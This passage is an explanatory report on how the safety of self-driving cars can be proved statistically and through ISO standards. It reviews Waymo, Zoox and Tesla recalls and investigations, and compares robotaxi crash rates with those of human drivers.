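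That is a minimum, because it allows for no deaths at all. Even a much safer fleet could easily fail the test:

| Fleet's true death rate | Expected deaths in 275 million miles | Chance of passing with no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3.0 | 5% |
| Half | 1.5 | 22% |
| A tenth | 0.3 | 74% |

After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20 per cent, and that about 96 people would die during that driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes a stricter target of one death per billion hours, a thousandth of its estimate for human drivers, and puts the data needed at about 30 billion miles.

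Injuries are common enough to make the test practical. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, $3/p$ is only 3.9 million miles. Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by 2026, which is far more than the test requires for injuries and not far from the minimum for deaths.

Test drives must also be compared with human driving on the same kinds of road. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?*, give Germany's 2019 death rate as 4.0 per billion kilometres overall but 1.1 on motorways. A system that drove only on motorways and matched the overall human rate would therefore have more than three times the human death rate for those roads.

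*Certified Control* (2021) objects that any change to the code invalidates the mileage evidence. By that standard, a company that updates its software every few weeks would never accumulate valid evidence. This seems too strict for a small change to a parking function, but retraining can alter every weight in a network, and the developer then has to show that the old miles still apply. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) offers a way to combine miles with confidence, held before the road tests, that the system meets its safety goal. The number of miles needed then depends on that confidence, which itself needs evidence.

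Using recorded data does not make it practical to prove safety directly. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly proving that a camera-based perception system is safe would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images, assuming that the public expects a death rate no higher than a tenth of that for human drivers. Labelling the images would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

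### Two detectors that miss the same pedestrian

Engineers often try to reach very low failure rates by combining components that fail separately. If two detectors each miss one object in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same object once in a million. If the misses have a correlation $\rho$, the joint rate is

$$p_{\text{both}} = p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1-p) \approx p^2 + \rho\,p$$

With a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$ between the two detectors' misses, the probability that both miss the same pedestrian is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times what it would be if the misses were independent. When one detector misses a pedestrian, the other misses the same person about 10 per cent of the time instead of 0.1 per cent.

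Gottschalk and colleagues measured much higher correlations between pairs of small image classifiers. For handwritten letters, the correlation was 0.71 when both networks trained on the same images and 0.58 when they trained on separate ones. For small photographs, the correlations were about 0.74 and 0.65. Giving the networks different architectures made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.6, a second detector would prevent only about 40 per cent of the first one's misses.

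The networks' errors coincided most on the images they were most confident about, where the correlation was close to 1, compared with 0.23 to 0.45 on the eighth of images where they were least certain. A system that compares two such networks would therefore miss many of their most confident mistakes. Some of these apparent mistakes may be correct classifications of mislabelled images.

The team also trained networks to make different mistakes, which could bring the average correlation down to zero but made the individual networks worse. Simulating different sensors helped more. The researchers used up to five two-dimensional views of three-dimensional digits as stand-ins for sensors, which reduced the correlation further, but not enough to give the full benefit of independence.

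These were toy tasks, and the networks got about 10 per cent of the letters and 30 per cent of the photographs wrong, so the figures do not apply to cars. A camera and a lidar differ far more than two views of a digit, but a van can hide a person from both sensors. Two networks trained on labels from the same annotators may also both miss objects that the annotators did not label.

Independence would also make testing much cheaper, if a developer could prove it. Showing directly that a pair of detectors misses fewer than one object in a million takes about 3 million objects without a joint miss. If the detectors are independent, it is enough to show that each misses fewer than one in 1,000, which takes about 3,700 objects per detector. However, the developer must then show that the correlation is no higher than about 0.001. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes roughly

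$$n \approx \frac{z^2}{p_{\text{target}}}$$

objects, where $p_{\text{target}}$ is the joint rate to be proved and $z^2$ is about 3 for ordinary levels of confidence. For one in a million, that is about 3 million objects again. Redundancy can make a car safer, but test data alone cannot cheaply show by how much.

### What the safety standards ask for

Since no single test is enough, the standards call for a reasoned argument supported by several kinds of evidence. The older ISO 26262 relies partly on engineers reading the code and on tests that exercise every part of it. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) reviews the research and reports on workshops with Swedish automotive experts, who confirmed that such practices largely do not suit neural networks. A reviewer can check a rule that tells the car to brake by reading it, but cannot check a network's hundreds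 of millions of weights that way.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. As Abrecht and colleagues explain, developers must validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. The standard also requires monitoring of cars in use, partly to check the estimate of that risk. A benchmark consists of scenarios that somebody has already recorded or imagined, so a score on it provides little information about the unknown ones.

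ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI components in road vehicles. It calls for developers to write an assurance argument, in which they state what the component must do for the vehicle to be safe and link each claim to evidence. It also calls for them to set requirements for their datasets and check that the datasets meet them. For a pedestrian detector, the developer would have to justify the metric, the choice of training and test locations, and the accuracy of the labels, and explain what the rest of the car does when the detector misses someone.

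Neither document sets an acceptable miss rate for all cars. The developer has to propose one and defend it for a particular vehicle and operational design domain (ODD). A detector good enough for a shuttle at 20 km/h, which can brake to a stop in about 2 metres, may have far too high a miss rate for a car on a country road.

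## Which of these failures have appeared on public roads

ISO 21448 requires companies to keep monitoring their cars after launch, and in the United States some of what they find becomes public. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The report starts a recall, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update or a limit on where the car may drive. NHTSA also opens its own investigations.

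The manufacturer writes the recall report, so its explanation of a defect is the company's account, not a regulator's finding. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank in its reports on school buses, construction zones and flooded roads, so the only clues are in the description of the defect, the chronology and the remedy. None of the three reports mentions a neural network.

### Stopped school buses

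Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), prompted by media reports. Austin's school district later documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, according to a district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025), the car drove past a bus "while the student was still in the road". The district asked Waymo to stop operating when pupils were travelling. NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall but declined to suspend its service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

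According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's software includes features that stop the car from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After that release, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the way. The features had not caused this problem in earlier releases.

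In these cases the car had already slowed or stopped for the bus, so the detector had probably worked. The change was in prediction, and it became dangerous because a feature acted on the predictions. The remedy prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the way. Waymo does not say that the prediction method was learned, but this is likely because its published design includes a "world decoder" that predicts other road users' movements.

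The update had reached all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the defect. The citations were all for events between 25 September and 14 November.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over incidents involving school buses. According to the filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its earlier inquiry happened after 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query will examine whether the recall remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA has not yet found that the remedy failed.

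A majority of incidents after the update does not mean that they became more frequent, because the period after it is much longer than the period before it. The first known event was on 22 September 2025, only eight weeks before the update was complete. If the cars had passed 20 buses in those eight weeks and 30 in the next 28 weeks of school, the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to about 1.1, even though most incidents followed the update. That would still be a poor result for a remedy meant to stop the behaviour.

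Waymo has replied that it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (Bot Mutiny and St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). This is encouraging, but a citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation, and schools were closed for much of the summer. A count of the stopped school buses the cars encountered, and how many they passed, would be better evidence.

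At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a robotaxi in Austin stopped for a school bus and requested help from a remote assistant in Michigan, who wrongly answered "No". The robotaxi then passed the bus. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the robotaxi had been the first vehicle to stop. Four human-driven vehicles passed the bus before the assistant answered, and a fifth followed the robotaxi past it. The robotaxi had requested help in time, so a better prediction method would not have prevented this violation, though a more confident detector might have made the question unnecessary.

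### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events in the spring of 2026. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

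Waymo says that in the May events the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning error, in which the car moves away from one hazard and into the closed lane. The second would be a perception error, or a failure to infer from correctly detected cones that the lane was closed. The phrase "and/or" leaves unclear which of these happened in any particular car.

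Waymo's remedy addressed both possibilities. The company updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow the car when it detects that it may be in one. It also made more remote assistance available. All the affected vehicles had the new software by 29 June.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the new recall report, quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, another three cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

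California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department pointed to two incidents. In one, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101. In the other, a robotaxi tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates the closure incident to 5 November, so it may not be the one that the recall report dates to 9 November. The restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (KQED, 2026).

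Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The suspension remains in place while Waymo develops a remedy.

The company reports no collisions or injuries in the eleven autumn events, but eleven is too few to show that entering a closed lane is fairly safe. Even if each entry had a 24 per cent chance of ending in a collision, there would be a 5 per cent chance that all eleven would end without one. The cars that entered together also met the same conditions, so the eleven entries provide less information than eleven independent trials would.

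After the June recall, Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that a company that put safety first would have started a rapid review after the first event on 11 April. Koopman counts construction zones as the third problem, after flooding and school buses, in which a quick fix led to further incidents and then a recall. The November events strengthen this criticism and fit the earlier warning that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may not be enough when hazards come in many forms. For example, a ramp closure sign in Phoenix and a row of cones near San Francisco mean much the same to a driver but look very different.

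### Floodwater, an officer's signal and a child behind an SUV

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of correct detection followed by a wrong decision. It is unclear from the report whether the decision came from a learned planner or from a stopping rule that engineers had set too loosely.

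Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) rather than immediately correcting that decision. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. These restrictions work only when the company can predict where the water will be, and Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report.

Waymo's second recall of 19 November concerns people directing traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a robotaxi was following a police officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. A human driver would normally assume that the instruction still applied while the officer was briefly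 out of view. Either the tracker lost track of the officer or the planner did not retain the instruction, and the published description fits both. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

The crash most similar to the case of a pedestrian hidden behind a van happened in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. A child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school at drop-off time and was struck by a Waymo car with no safety operator. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) noted in its opening document that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, all of which were reasons for the planner to slow down before the child was visible. The document does not establish whether the car was driving too fast for the scene or detected the child late.

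### Smoke, glare and unexpected braking

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software in July 2026 because smoke might confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). Smoke, like fog, hides objects from cameras and scatters laser light. But "confused" could mean that a car missed an object in the smoke, mistook the smoke for a solid object, or recognised the smoke and responded badly.

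The link to poor visibility is more direct for Tesla. NHTSA is investigating crashes that happened while the company's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise, was switched on. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the news site Electrek, describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras' performance. The investigation, EA26002, covers about 3.2 million cars. It is an engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall.

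On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. One concerns an internal document whose title, in the Chinese report, means "radar saves us". Tesla began removing the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and relied on cameras instead. The regulator suspects the document shows what Tesla knew about the weaknesses of a camera-only system. NHTSA also asked about a 2024 change to the warning drivers receive when the system is degraded, from red with a sound to yellow without one.

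The crashes resemble benchmark results in which glare and fog lowered accuracy without always lowering the network's confidence. But the nine crashes are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published how far these cars drove in glare, fog or dust. The crashes also cannot be attributed to the network alone, because each car had a supervising driver who did not step in or could not do so in time, perhaps because the warning was easy to overlook.

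NHTSA closed another Tesla inquiry on the day it sent those requests. It had opened the inquiry in 2022, covering 695,000 vehicles, after about 300 reports of Model 3 and Model Y cars slowing down unexpectedly. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), drivers filed 45 reports in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA noted that Tesla had released updates in early 2022 to address the problem. It also judged the danger low because the cars stayed in their lanes and the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision.

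Of the problems described here, only this one appears to have largely gone away. The fall in reports is too large to dismiss, although some owners may have stopped complaining. It does not show why the cars braked. False detections are a likely cause, and developers can reduce them by raising a threshold, but the system then misses more real objects. The closing of the inquiry does not show whether this happened in Tesla's cars.

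### Matching the incidents to the survey categories

The following matches are inferences from the published descriptions. The last column gives another explanation that would fit the same facts.

| Incident | Closest category in the surveys | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | A prediction error that grows between components | A hand-written priority that was wrong from the start |
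| Closed freeway lanes | A scene-level corner case, in which familiar cones have an unfamiliar arrangement | Correct recognition, but too much weight on other hazards |
| Floodwater | A planner that has rarely seen the right action in training | A hand-set limit for when to stop |
| Officer's signal | A track lost during occlusion | A planner without a memory for instructions |
| Zoox and smoke | Distribution shift in the sensor data | A wrong response to smoke that the car recognised |
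| Tesla in glare, fog and dust | Distribution shift, perhaps with overconfidence | A weak warning and an inattentive driver |
| Tesla's unexpected braking | Brittle or false detections | Overcautious braking rules |

Distribution shift appears twice in these accounts and a corner case once, which fits the surveys' emphasis on both. But at least two of the clearest accounts, those of the school buses and the floodwater, concern what the car did after it detected the hazard. The perception surveys contain little about that stage.

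None of these accounts lists wrong labels, leaked test data or an adversarial attack as a cause. Attacks may be absent because they are rare on public roads. Wrong labels and leaked test data occur long before the crash, so a report may not mention them even if they contributed. For example, if annotators had left cones unlabelled in a training set, the recall report could still truthfully describe the result as "failing to recognize the construction zone".

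Official defect categories do not identify the failed component either. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the spring recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), lists the defect under self-driving "software", which could mean any part of the system. To show which component failed, a company would need to publish much more, such as the detected objects, predicted paths and planned path for the seconds before an event. The NTSB published this kind of record for the Tempe crash, so outsiders can trace that failure from one object label to the next. Such a record would be less useful for an end-to-end model, because its intermediate outputs may not have determined the path.

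### Crash rates compared with human drivers

To judge whether robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers, researchers compare their crashes per mile. A list of failures cannot show this because it leaves out the trips on which nothing went wrong.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars with a human benchmark in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They used 56.7 million miles that the cars had driven without a human driver up to the end of January 2025. They took the crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and the mileage from Waymo's published figures. Waymo's rate was lower by a statistically significant margin for all three outcomes they compared: crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag went off, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse.

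The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer than human drivers (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and no type of crash was significantly more common than with human drivers.

The human baseline makes a big difference to such figures. Kusano and colleagues matched it to the vehicle types, road types and locations in which Waymo operated, which is much fairer than using a national average. But it still covers all drivers on those roads, including drunk, tired and distracted ones and those in old cars without automatic braking. That baseline is sensible for deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries in a city, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober, attentive driver in a new car would need a stricter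 baseline. Researchers also have to decide how to allow for the many minor human crashes that are never reported to the police.

The study provides limited evidence about the recalls because its data end more than six months before the software release that caused the school bus defect. It also compares driving only on city streets, so it does not measure how often a car enters a closed freeway lane.

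Waymo has since driven much further, and Rivers reports that the company now claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Serious crashes are rare, so this figure is uncertain. For example, if human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had five, the reduction would be 95 per cent, with an interval of roughly 88 to 98 per cent. The usual calculation assumes that crashes are independent, but a software defect shared by many cars can cause related crashes, which would make the true range wider.

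### How a low crash rate can hide a recurring failure

A crash rate adds up the contributions of every kind of situation. Let $f_k$ be how often a car meets situation $k$ per mile, $q_k$ the probability that it handles the situation wrongly, and $c_k$ the probability that the error leads to an injury. The rate of injury crashes is then

$$r = \sum_k f_k\,q_k\,c_k$$

Suppose that human drivers have 300 injury crashes per 100 million miles and a robotaxi fleet has 60, a reduction of 80 per cent. The fleet meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles, or 20,000 times in that distance. A new defect makes the cars pass 2 per cent of those buses, and one pass in 1,000 injures a child:

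$$20{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.001 = 0.4$$

The defect causes 400 illegal passes but adds only 0.4 expected injury crashes to the 60. The reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers falls from 80.0 to 79.9 per cent, a change far too small to notice in the crash data. Both sets of figures are correct, but a regulator who looked only at the average would conclude that nothing had changed, and one who looked only at the 400 passes might conclude that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

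The average also gives all injuries much the same weight. Most people would consider a child being hit while getting off a school bus worse than a passenger being bruised in a rear-end collision, and would expect a company to prevent the child's injury even if the overall injury rate were very low.

Self-driving cars that share software repeat rare failures in a way that human drivers do not. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver usually reads it correctly. Seven Waymo cars made the same kind of mistake on a single day in May because they ran the same system in similar conditions. Shared software also lets a company correct thousands of cars within days, if it has found the real cause.

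The number of such events will also rise as the fleet grows unless the failure rate per mile falls. Claims Journal mentions October 2026 press reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000 vehicles, about four and a half times the number in the November recalls.

Comparing human drivers with self-driving cars in these rare situations would be more informative than arguing from the average. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall, but the recall report does not include the figures. In the Austin incident, five human drivers passed the same bus, so the human rate is not zero. If companies published how many stopped buses and closed lanes their cars met, and how many they handled wrongly, regulators could compare those rates with human ones without waiting for a crash.
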